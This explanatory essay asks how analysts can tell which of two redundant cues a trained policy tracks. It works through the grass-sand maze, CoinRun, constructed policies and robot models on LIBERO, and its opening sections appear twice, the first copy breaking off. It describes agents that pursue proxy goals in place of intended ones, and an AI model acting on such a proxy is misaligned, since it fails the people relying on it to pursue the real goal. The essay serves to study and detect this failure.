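# Which cue a trained policy tracks when it encodes both redundantly

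## Two correlated cues and the question of which one a policy tracks

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the trained function that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Training works by trial and error and makes actions more likely when they lead to reward, a number the designers attach to outcomes they want. A cue is any feature of the observation that could guide the action. The designers usually want the policy to follow one cue, the target. A proxy is another cue that happened to agree with the target during training, so a policy that followed the proxy earned just as much reward. When the two cues later disagree, it matters which one the policy follows, but its training reward cannot show which one that is.

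*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies policies that track the proxy instead of the intended goal. It defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent trained on a reward R scores badly in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward R′. The definition excludes agents that score badly because they lose their capabilities in the new environment. In the paper's best-known example, the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and when the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same kind of example to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal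 misspecification, in which developers give the system a goal that is a poor stand-in for what they want. CoinRun is not a case of misspecification because the reward was for the coin, as intended.

The candidate proxies are not always obvious. The CoinRun agent might have been moving right, or heading for the wall that stood next to the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies.

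Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state exactly when training fails to separate two goals. A goal, for them, is a reward function, and a level is one particular configuration of the environment. Write V(π) for the reward a policy π can expect to accumulate in a level, with later rewards counting for less. The level is non-distinguishing if

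argmax V_proxy(π) ⊆ argmax V_true(π),

that is, if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen margin. Real training finds only approximately optimal policies, and the paper proves that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the tolerance of that approximation (with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1), then at least one acceptable result of training pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. Two cues that always agree put the share at zero, so the condition holds whatever the tolerance. The theorem establishes only that such a policy is possible; which policy training actually finds depends on the network and the algorithm.

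Designers who still control training can add levels where the cues disagree. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved generalization. For someone who has only the finished policy, the natural method is to intervene by setting one variable from outside, letting the rest of the system run as usual, and observing the action. If the action would have been different had only this cue been different, the action counterfactually depends on the cue.

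### The grass-sand maze

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes a small experiment with two trained agents, A and B, in a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the foot of the T, walks to the junction and turns left or right, and a reward pill lies at the end of one arm. The floor is covered with either sand or grass. In the accompanying code, Google DeepMind's *agent_debugger*, a randomly drawn type of world determines both the floor and the pill's location. Sand goes with a pill in the left arm and grass with a pill in the right. (The paper's table of results pairs grass with left, which appears to be a swapped label, since both the paper's text and the code have it the other way.) The floor and the pill's location don't affect each other. They are correlated because the type of world is a common cause of both, which statisticians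 call a confounder.

An agent can therefore reach the pill by looking for the pill or by looking at the floor, and its behaviour will look the same either way. Over 1,000 rollouts (complete runs through the maze), agent A went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left, as if it were following the pill. The experimenters then placed the pill on the left by intervention, so that its position no longer depended on the type of world and the floor varied independently. The probability that agent A went left fell to 0.536.

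In the notation of causal inference, the first number is P(left | pill left) and the second is P(left | do(pill left)), where "do" marks a value that somebody has set rather than seen. The adjustment formula connects the second quantity to the agent's behaviour on each kind of floor:

P(left | do(pill left)) = P(left | pill left, sand) · P(sand) + P(left | pill left, grass) · P(grass).

Sand and grass are equally likely. If agent A goes by the floor alone, the first conditional probability is close to 1 and the second close to 0, so the sum is about one half, near what the experiment found. With 1,000 rollouts the standard error is about 0.016, so the small excess over one half is weak evidence that the pill has any influence. When the pill's position is only observed, all the weight falls on the sand term, because a pill on the left never occurs with grass. Observation alone therefore cannot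 supply the grass term. Delétang and colleagues claim more generally that answering their questions about agents takes chosen manipulations as well as observation.

Agent B shows the opposite pattern. It goes where the experimenters put the pill, and setting the floor does not steer it.

The experiment shows that agent A tracks the floor and agent B tracks the pill. The answer is clear partly because the intervention breaks the correlation between the cues, which observation cannot do, and partly because each of these agents responds to one cue and is barely affected by the other. The method does not guarantee that second condition.

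### An agent that has learned both cues

Suppose a third agent, C, has learned to use both the pill and the floor through two separate pathways, either of which is enough to pick the arm. Training gives no reason to rule this out, because all three agents earn the same reward in the maze.

We can remove the cues one at a time. Leaving both arms empty removes the pill, and covering the sand or grass with plain tiles removes the floor cue. The table gives idealised figures for how often each agent turns towards the arm that the cues indicated before either was removed. The figures for A and B simplify their behaviour, and those for C are invented.

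| Agent | Nothing removed | Pill removed | Floor cue removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, floor only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, pill only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C, either cue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Removing the pill does not change agent A's action, but removing the floor cue does, so the floor cue matters to A and the pill does not. Agent C guesses when both cues are removed, so the two together matter to it, and nothing else in the maze could indicate where to go. But removing either cue alone does not change C's action, so the reasoning used for A would imply that neither cue matters to C.

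If changing a cue changes the action, the cue matters. But it is a mistake to conclude that a cue doesn't matter because removing it leaves the action unchanged, since something else can produce the same action in its place. Philosophers of causation have debated such cases for decades under the names of overdetermination and preemption.

Delétang and colleagues moved the pill while the floor varied, rather than removing a cue. This procedure would not yield the answer "neither" for agent C, but the resulting number is hard to interpret. In half the runs, the pill and the floor would point the same way and agent C would follow them. In the other half they would point opposite ways, and knowing that C has two sufficient pathways does not settle what it would do. The probability of going left when the experimenter places the pill on the left could therefore be anything from 0.5 to 1. If C always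 followed the floor in these conflicts, the probability would be 0.5, the same as for an agent with no pathway for the pill. The drop from 0.996 to 0.536 therefore shows that agent A does not follow the pill when there is sand or grass to follow, but it does not show what agent A would do on a plain floor.

The nearest controlled evidence on how often training produces something like agent C comes from image classifiers, not policies, and it suggests that an even split is unusual. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on image sets in which two features, such as shape and colour, each predicted the label perfectly. They then measured how well a simple linear decoder could recover each feature from the networks' internal activations. One of the two was always substantially easier to recover. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape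 was easier than texture, the same order as in an untrained network. The feature that was harder to recover sometimes became even harder to recover than it had been before training.

Work on agents also finds a preference for one cue, although not always the same one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a fixed colour and shape, then offered them pairs of objects across more than 250 test environments. In their mazes, shape generally influenced the choice more than colour. Which cue an agent prefers evidently depends on the particular network, images and training,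 so a designer cannot predict it from the two cues alone. Brown and Young also trained some agents on two goals in sequence. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agents valued its new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young connect this with gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others. Roughly, once one cue already earns the reward, little error remains to train a second.

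I would not conclude that agent C is a philosopher's invention, though.

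## Two correlated cues and the question of which one a policy tracks

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the trained function that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Training works by trial and error, making actions more likely when they lead to reward, a number the designers attach to outcomes they want. A cue is any feature of the observation that could guide the action. The designers usually want the policy to follow one cue, the target. A proxy is another cue that happened to agree with the target during training, so a policy following the proxy received just as much reward. Training reward therefore cannot show which of the two cues the policy follows, and this matters when they later indicate different actions.

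*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that track the proxy instead of the intended goal. It defines goal misgeneralization as a case where an agent trained on a reward R scores badly in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward R′. An agent that loses its capabilities in the new environment does not qualify. The best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same kind of example to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where developers give the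 system a goal that is itself a poor stand-in for what they want. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, as intended, so its failure was not due to misspecification.

The candidate proxies are not always obvious. The CoinRun agent might have been heading right or towards the end wall, which was next to the coin in training. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So the policy and the critic had learned different proxies.

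Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state exactly when training fails to separate two goals. A goal, for them, is a reward function, and a level is one particular configuration of the environment. Write V(π) for the reward a policy π can expect to accumulate in a level, with later rewards counting for less. The level is non-distinguishing if

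argmax V_proxy(π) ⊆ argmax V_true(π),

that is, if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen margin. Real training finds only approximately optimal policies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the tolerance of that approximation (with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1), then at least one acceptable result of training pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. Two cues that always agree put the share at zero, so the condition holds whatever the tolerance. The theorem establishes only that such a policy is possible; which policy training actually finds depends on the network and the algorithm.

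Designers who still control training can add levels where the cues disagree. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved how well the agent generalized. Someone who receives a finished policy needs another method, and the natural one is to intervene by setting one variable, letting the rest of the system run as usual, and observing the action. The action counterfactually depends on a cue if changing only that cue would have changed the action.

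### The grass-sand maze

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with two trained agents, A and B, in a T-shaped maze. Each agent starts at the foot of the T, walks to the junction and turns left or right, and a reward pill lies at the end of one arm. Either sand or grass covers the floor. In the accompanying code, Google DeepMind's *agent_debugger*, the program first draws a type of world at random, which determines both the floor and the location of the pill. Sand goes with a pill in the left arm and grass with a pill in the right. (The floor entries in the paper's table of results pair grass with left, which looks like a swapped label, since the paper's text and the code both pair grass with right.) The floor and the pill don't influence each other. They are correlated because they share a common cause, which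 statisticians call a confounder.

An agent can therefore reach the pill by tracking either the pill or the floor, and observation alone can't distinguish the two. Over 1,000 rollouts (complete runs through the maze), agent A went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left, as an agent tracking the pill would. The experimenters then placed the pill on the left by intervention, so that its position no longer depended on the type of world and the floor could vary independently. The probability that agent A went left fell to 0.536.

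In the notation of causal inference, 0.996 is P(left | pill left) and 0.536 is P(left | do(pill left)), where "do" marks a value that somebody has set rather than seen. The adjustment formula connects the interventional quantity to the agent's behaviour on each kind of floor:

P(left | do(pill left)) = P(left | pill left, sand) · P(sand) + P(left | pill left, grass) · P(grass).

Sand and grass are equally likely. If agent A goes by the floor alone, it goes left almost always on sand and almost never on grass, so the sum is about one half, close to the experimental result. (With 1,000 rollouts the standard error of such a proportion is about 0.016, so the small excess over one half is weak evidence that the pill has any influence.) When the pill is merely observed on the left, all the weight falls on the sand term. In training, a pill on the left never occurs with grass, so further observation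 cannot supply the grass term. Delétang and colleagues claim more generally that answering questions of this kind about an agent requires chosen manipulations as well as observation.

Agent B shows the opposite pattern. It goes where the experimenters put the pill, and setting the floor does not steer it.

The experiment shows that agent A tracks the floor and agent B tracks the pill. The result is clear partly because the intervention breaks the correlation between the cues, which observation cannot do. It is also clear because each of these agents responds to one cue and barely to the other, which the method does not guarantee.

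### An agent that has learned both cues

Suppose a third agent, C, has learned to use the pill and the floor through two separate pathways, either of which is enough to pick the arm. Training gives no reason to rule this out, because C earns the same reward as A and B in the training maze.

We can remove the cues one at a time, the pill by leaving both arms empty and the floor cue by replacing the sand or grass with plain tiles. The table gives idealised figures for how often each agent turns towards the arm that the cues originally indicated. The rows for A and B simplify the behaviour of the real agents, and the row for C is stipulated.

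| Agent | Nothing removed | Pill removed | Floor cue removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, floor only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, pill only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C, either cue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Removing the pill does not change agent A's action, but removing the floor cue does, so the floor cue matters to A and the pill does not. Agent C can only guess when both cues are removed, so the two together matter to C, and it cannot be using anything else in the maze to choose where to go. Yet removing either cue alone does not change C's action, so the reasoning used for A would imply that neither cue matters to C.

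If changing a cue changes the action, the cue matters. But a cue can also matter when removing it leaves the action unchanged, because something else can produce the same action, so the converse inference fails. Philosophers of causation have long debated events with this structure, which they call overdetermination and preemption.

Delétang and colleagues moved the pill while the floor varied, rather than removing either cue, so their procedure need not yield the answer "neither" for agent C. But the number it gives is hard to interpret. In half the runs the pill and the floor would point the same way, and agent C would follow them. In the other half they would point opposite ways, and C's two sufficient pathways do not determine what it would do then, so the probability that it goes left when an experimenter places the pill on the left could be anything from 0.5 to 1. If C always followed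 the floor in these conflicts, the probability would be 0.5, the same as for an agent with no pathway for the pill. The drop from 0.996 to 0.536 therefore shows that agent A does not go by the pill when it has sand or grass to go by, but not what it would do on a plain floor.

The nearest controlled evidence, which comes from image classifiers rather than policies, suggests that training rarely produces an even split like agent C's. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built image sets in which two features, such as shape and colour, each predicted the label perfectly. They trained networks on these sets and measured how well a linear decoder could recover each feature from the networks' internal activations. One feature was always substantially easier to recover than the other. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture, which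 was also the order in an untrained network. The less recoverable feature was sometimes harder to recover than it had been before training.

In experiments, agents also prefer one cue, although not always the same one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually chose the gem (89% of the time, n = 102), following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a fixed colour and shape, then offered them pairs of objects across more than 250 test environments. In their mazes, shape tended to influence the choice more strongly than colour. Evidently the preferred cue depends on the network, images and training, and a designer cannot predict it from the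 two cues alone. Brown and Young also trained some agents on two goals in sequence. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agents came to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. They connect this with gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others. Roughly, once an agent can get the reward by following one cue, there is little error left to train a second.

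Even so, agent C could still exist. A feature that is harder to recover may still be present, and what a decoder can recover is not the same as what the network uses. A weak pathway that adds nothing visible while a stronger one is working may still be enough to choose between two arms when the stronger one is gone. A version of C with one strong and one weak pathway seems more likely than one with two equally strong pathways, and it produces the same row in the table.

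### Three situations that look alike

Taking something away and seeing no change is a common result, and agent C is only one way to get it.

A network can store a single cue in many components at once. Ablating one component, which means replacing its activation with an uninformative value, may then have no effect because the others still carry the cue. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, for example, several channels appear to carry the location of the same piece of cheese. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) measures such redundancy in vision networks by masking a subset of neurons and checking how closely the remaining activations still match the feature. A closer match means more redundancy, and the paper found that complex features are less redundant than simple ones. However many components store the cue, the policy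 still depends on that one cue, so changing it in the observation changes the action. The only open question is where the network stores it.

In agent C, each of the two cues is sufficient, and the tests on the observation are the ones that find nothing. Redundant cues are common. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) divides images into separate bands, for instance by spatial frequency, and finds that many different bands each predict the right answer. Trained networks do not completely remove this redundancy from their learned features. These results show that the information is redundant, but not that a network's output would survive the loss of any given band.

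A policy may use one cue in some circumstances and another elsewhere, with no redundancy between them. Delétang and colleagues give an example in a room with a key, a door and a reward behind the door. The door is open in some episodes and closed in others, and whether their agent A goes for the key depends on the door. The key's position therefore guides the agent in only some episodes.

Averages hide this last case. A T-maze agent might follow the pill in half of its episodes and the floor cue in the other half. Removing the pill then leaves half the episodes unaffected and forces the agent to guess in the rest, so its success rate falls from 1 to 0.75. Removing the floor cue has the same effect. An analyst who sees only the averages might report weak reliance on both cues, although the agent relies entirely on one cue in each episode. The two losses of 0.25 add up to the loss of 0.5 from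 removing both cues. For agent C, the separate losses are zero and the joint loss is still 0.5, so comparing the sum of the separate losses with the joint loss at least distinguishes these two agents.

The situations can also occur together. Agent C's pathway for the floor might be spread over dozens of channels. Ablating any one channel would then change nothing for two unrelated reasons, because the other channels still carry information about the floor and because the pill is still in view.

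## Testing the cues one at a time, together and in conflict

An analyst who can edit the maze but cannot inspect the network's internals can remove one cue, remove both, show one cue alone, or make the two point to different arms. Each test rules out some policies but not others. A constructed example shows which ones, because we know how every policy in it works.

### Four constructed policies

Let p be the pill cue and f the floor cue. Each is +1 if it points left, −1 if it points right and 0 if it is absent. A policy combines them into a single number g and goes left with probability

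P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5g)),

which is the logistic function of 5g. It equals 0.993 when g is 1, 0.5 when g is 0 and 0.007 when g is −1. The four policies, all invented, differ only in how they compute g:

- Saturating: g is p + f, clipped to the range −1 to 1.
- Pill-first: g is p, unless the pill is absent, in which case g is f.
- Floor-first: g is f, unless the floor cue is absent, in which case g is p.
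- Pill-only: g is p.

The table gives the probability of going left in every setting of the two cues.

| Pill p | Floor f | Saturating | Pill-first | Floor-first | Pill-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| +1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 0 | +1 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
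| −1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

In training the cues always agree, so only the first and last rows ever occur, and there all four policies behave identically.

When both cues point left, removing the floor cue changes nothing for any of the policies, because pill-only never used the floor and the other three still have the pill. If we remove the pill instead, pill-only drops to 0.5 and the other three stay at 0.993. As with agent C, the lack of a drop shows only that the policy didn't need the cue in that setting.

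Removing both cues takes every policy to 0.5. If a policy had kept going left in the bare maze, it would have been using some third cue, or would simply have had a habit of turning left. The joint removal also lets us compute the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. Writing v(p, f) for the probability of going left, the interaction between the two removals is

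[v(1,1) − v(0,0)] − [v(1,1) − v(0,1)] − [v(1,1) − v(1,0)] = v(1,0) + v(0,1) − v(1,1) − v(0,0).

For pill-only this is 0. For each of the other three it is 0.493, because removing either cue alone does not reduce performance, but removing both reduces it to chance. This value shows that the cues can substitute for each other, but it is the same whether the policy prioritizes the pill, prioritizes the floor or adds the two cues together.

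With only two cues, showing the pill alone is the same experiment as removing the floor cue, but the first is compared with a bare maze and the second with a maze containing both cues. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey that brings 26 methods of explaining models into one framework, treats "include individual" and "remove individual" as separate ways of summarising a feature's influence, and the two can give different results when cues are redundant. Removing the floor cue doesn't lower the saturating policy's probability of going left when the pill is present, but adding it to a bare maze raises that probability by 0.493. The floor cue is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The sign of the interaction also depends on the starting point. It is −0.493 for the three redundant policies when measured as gains from a bare maze, so any report of an interaction has to include its starting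 point.

Putting the cues in conflict distinguishes the three policies that removing a cue does not. When the pill points left and the floor points right, the saturating policy goes left half the time, the pill-first policy almost always and the floor-first policy almost never. But the pill-only policy also goes left with probability 0.993, the same as pill-first. Distinguishing all four policies therefore takes both tests, but only two settings, one with the pill removed and one with the cues in conflict.

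The difference between pill-first and pill-only policies would matter to a designer. The two act alike in every maze with a pill, so a conflict test would suggest that both follow the intended cue. In a maze with no pill, the floor affects only the pill-first policy.

Fixing the pill on the left and randomising the floor, as in the grass-sand experiment, would give 0.747, 0.993, 0.5 and 0.993 for the four policies, so this test would also fail to separate pill-first from pill-only.

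A policy that follows the pill in half of the mazes and the floor in the other half would also score 0.5 in the conflict row. Repeating the test many times in the same maze distinguishes it from the saturating policy, which is equally likely to follow either cue in every rollout.

### Instructions and layouts in robot policies

A vision-language-action model is a policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot arm movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. In LIBERO-Object, one part of the collection, each task has its own arrangement of distracting objects, so the layout alone identifies the task. The instruction is the target cue, and the layout is a proxy that agrees with it.

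In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the instructions had little effect on a model called OpenVLA-OFT. They considered whether the model understood the rewordings, picked out keywords, or hardly used the instruction. When they left the instruction blank, success on LIBERO-Object stayed about the same, which neither understanding nor keywords can explain. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. They concluded that the model ignores the instruction.

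Both results also fit a layout-first policy, which would use the instruction if the layout left the task open. Xie and Alanwar (2026) provide evidence on this in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, where they ran removal and conflict tests on the same architecture while varying how much the layout revealed about the task. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. The model carried out a swapped instruction in 97% of episodes, but completed the intended task in 10 to 13% when the instruction was gibberish or empty. In LIBERO-Object, the model followed a swapped instruction in at most 1% of episodes and completed the scene's own task in 97 to 100%. Replacing the instruction with gibberish did not reduce success.

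Those figures come from copies of the model trained separately on each part of LIBERO. A single copy trained on both kinds of scene followed the swapped instruction in 98% of LIBERO-Goal episodes and 0% of LIBERO-Object episodes, so it cannot be a layout-only policy. It is harder to say whether it is layout-first, because LIBERO-Goal is a different scene and the model may have learned to use instructions only there. A proper removal test would keep the LIBERO-Object scenes and remove only what the layout reveals about the task.

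Xie and Alanwar ran the same tests on a second model, π0.5. On LIBERO-Object it carried out the swapped instruction in 28% of episodes, the scene's own task in 30% and neither in 42%. Unreadable instructions cut its success to between 62 and 72%, so the two cues are only partly redundant for this model. A policy given contradictory cues may complete neither task, an outcome the T-maze cannot produce because it has only two arms.

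Scores that count only which cue won hide how often the answer matched neither. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this point in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* about a widely used set of images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. The usual score is the share of shape answers among all the answers that match either cue. A classifier that names the shape for 8% of images and the texture for 2% therefore gets the same score as one that names the shape for 80% and the texture for 20%. When Kim and colleagues let a large group of convolutional networks choose from all their labels, the networks named the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21% on average, so about three quarters of the answers matched neither cue.

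### What counts as an absent cue

In the constructed example, a cue is absent when its value is 0. The floor in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* is always either grass or sand, so no value means "absent", and an analyst who wants to remove it has to choose a replacement. *Explaining by Removing* lists ways to remove a feature, including setting it to zero or a default value, blurring it, replacing it with values drawn from a distribution, and training a separate model that never receives it.

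The result can depend on how the instruction is corrupted. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies after replacing either the object names with random nouns or the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeded in 98.2% of episodes with the original instruction, 96.6% with random nouns and 64.9% with a random sentence. The random nouns alone would suggest that the instruction barely matters, although replacing the whole sentence removes a third of the successes. Replacing only the nouns leaves the rest of the instruction in place, so the policy may still be using the verb, the destination or the familiar shape of the sentence. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5's success rates in the same three conditions were 98.0%, 81.5% and 11.7%. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead replaces every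 instruction with a generic command such as "do something". With these commands, an earlier model, π0, succeeded in 43.4% of LIBERO-Object episodes and 2.2% of LIBERO-Goal episodes.

Training a new model without a cue tests whether the task requires that cue. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot policy that never received instructions succeeded in 44.6% of episodes across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that did. The images must therefore be nearly sufficient for those tasks, but a policy trained with instructions might still depend on them.

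Replacement values also tend to be ones the policy never encountered in training, so it may react to the replacement itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of photographs and gave them to a standard image classifier. The pattern of black squares became a cue, and the classifier began to predict "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first. The bias largely disappeared in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, because they could drop patches from its input altogether. Training the standard classifier on images with missing patches also reduced the bias.

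Plain tiles could have the same effect in the maze. Suppose a floor-first policy treats them as sand. With the pill on the left and tiles on the floor, it goes left with probability 0.993, as the table predicts. With the pill on the right, it still goes left with probability 0.993, although the table predicts 0.007. An analyst who skips the lower rows of the table because they look like mirror images of the upper ones will miss this error.

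The bare maze shows whether the policy has a default. If a policy turns left in 80% of bare mazes, the analyst should measure a cue's effect from 0.8, not 0.5. Xie and Alanwar found a default of this kind in LIBERO-Goal. Given an empty instruction, the robot always carried out the same task, so it succeeded only when that task was the right one. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) measures a similar bias as the shift in how often a model gives each answer when parts of its inputs are missing. In one of its examples, masking irrelevant regions of medical scans pushes the predictions towards "healthy" while the tumour is still visible.

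Ranking two cues by how much accuracy falls when each is removed also requires showing that the removals are comparable in strength, because one may do more damage than the other. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and suppressed texture by smoothing. An ordinary convolutional network kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 28% after a fine-grained shuffle, which suggests that it relies mostly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that the two operations may not destroy equal amounts of information. They estimated the damage from each by how far it blurred the boundaries between categories in a fixed set of hand-designed image features, then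 compared operations that did similar damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy when texture was suppressed than when shape was. They also replaced the shuffle with a smooth distortion, so matching the damage may not explain the whole reversal.

### When nothing changes

If removing a cue changes nothing, another cue may have taken over, or the measurement may have been unable to show a change. For example, a fifth policy for the maze could have g = p + f and no clipping. With both cues pointing left, g is 2 and the probability of going left is 0.99995. Removing one cue halves g but lowers the probability only to 0.993, because the probability is still close to its ceiling of 1. The two cues contribute separately and equally to g, so their interaction is zero when measured on g, but it is 0.487 when measured on probability, almost as high as for the saturating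 policy.

Weakening the cues brings the policy's probability of going left down from the ceiling. If a faded pill and a patchy floor are represented by p = f = 0.5, the unclipped policy goes left with probability 0.993 when it has both cues and 0.924 when it has one. The saturating policy gives the same two figures, since its sum just reaches the clipping point when both cues are present. Pill-first stays at 0.924 with one cue or both. Weak cues can therefore separate a policy that adds the cues from one that ranks them, without any conflict. They also show that redundancy depends on the setting as well as the policy. The saturating policy can do without either cue when both are strong, but needs both to reach 0.993 when they are weak.

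The meaning of "no interaction" also depends on the scale. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of disturbances, such as a shifted camera combined with altered lighting, and defined a gap that is zero when the success rate under both disturbances times the rate under neither equals the product of the two single-disturbance rates. If each disturbance alone halves a success rate of 1 and the two together reduce it to 0.25, this gap is zero. On the additive definition used above, however, the interaction is −0.25, because the joint loss is 0.75 and the separate losses add up to 1. Both definitions are valid, but figures calculated with one should not be compared with figures calculated with the other.

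Sampling error also limits these tests. To support a claim that removing a cue has no effect, the confidence interval must lie wholly inside a margin, chosen beforehand, below which an effect would not matter. With 200 rollouts in each setting, the 95% interval on the difference between the unclipped policy's two probabilities is roughly ±1.1 percentage points, which is wider than the true difference of 0.7 points. If a simulator can repeat a rollout from the same random seed with only one cue changed, the analyst can run a sharper test by counting the rollouts in which the action changed. If none of n rollouts changed, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 rollouts.

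Xie and Alanwar ran 450 robot episodes at each level of damage to the instruction and report intervals of about 4 points, which are precise enough to distinguish 97% from 0% but not to rule out an effect of 2 points. Jiang, Cao and colleagues found that random nouns lowered π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object by 1.6 points and raised it by 1.8 points on LIBERO-Long, a set of longer tasks. Random nouns are unlikely to help a robot, so changes of this size are probably noise.

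### Cues left out of the test

Every test so far assumes that the analyst knows the cues. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to see why Langosco and colleagues' agent had chosen a yellow gem over a red line. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem.

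An agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red and green together. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one channel, which varied with the random seed used in training. Many agents showed no strong preference between a red line and a green one, which the researchers take as a sign that these agents had learned to use both channels. The original test of colour against shape had therefore not separated red from green, two closely correlated cues. The researchers also found that an agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time just because it lay on the way, so in a conflict test, choosing an object in 80% of episodes already amounts to a full preference.

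Robot policies have a hidden cue of this kind. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on LIBERO-Object by swapping the requested object with another one and recording where the gripper first closed. Five models went almost exclusively to the place where the requested object had stood in training. They could have got that place from either the scene or the instruction, because both indicated it in this test. A second conflict test therefore left the scene unchanged and requested a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the place associated with the scene's original task. Two others, and usually π0.5, went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scene. These models were using the instruction to recall a location rather than to find the object in view.

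π0.5 was the only model that sometimes reached the moved object, in 42 of 200 episodes. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where another task's target had been in training, so the model may have reached for a remembered location rather than an object it saw. When Zhang and colleagues excluded those cases, the count fell to 29.

This may help to explain why two groups reached different conclusions about whether the policy follows the scene or the instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues also changed the requested object while leaving the scene alone, and found that π0.5 headed for the original object in 86.5% of trials and for the newly requested one in 13.0%. That policy seems to follow the scene, whereas Zhang and colleagues found one that mostly follows the instruction. But Jiang, Cao and colleagues scored which object the arm went for. If the original object stands where the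 newly requested one stood in training, an arm that follows the instruction to the remembered place will go for the original object, and the trial would be scored as following the scene. The two groups may also have used different versions of the model, which could explain the disagreement instead.

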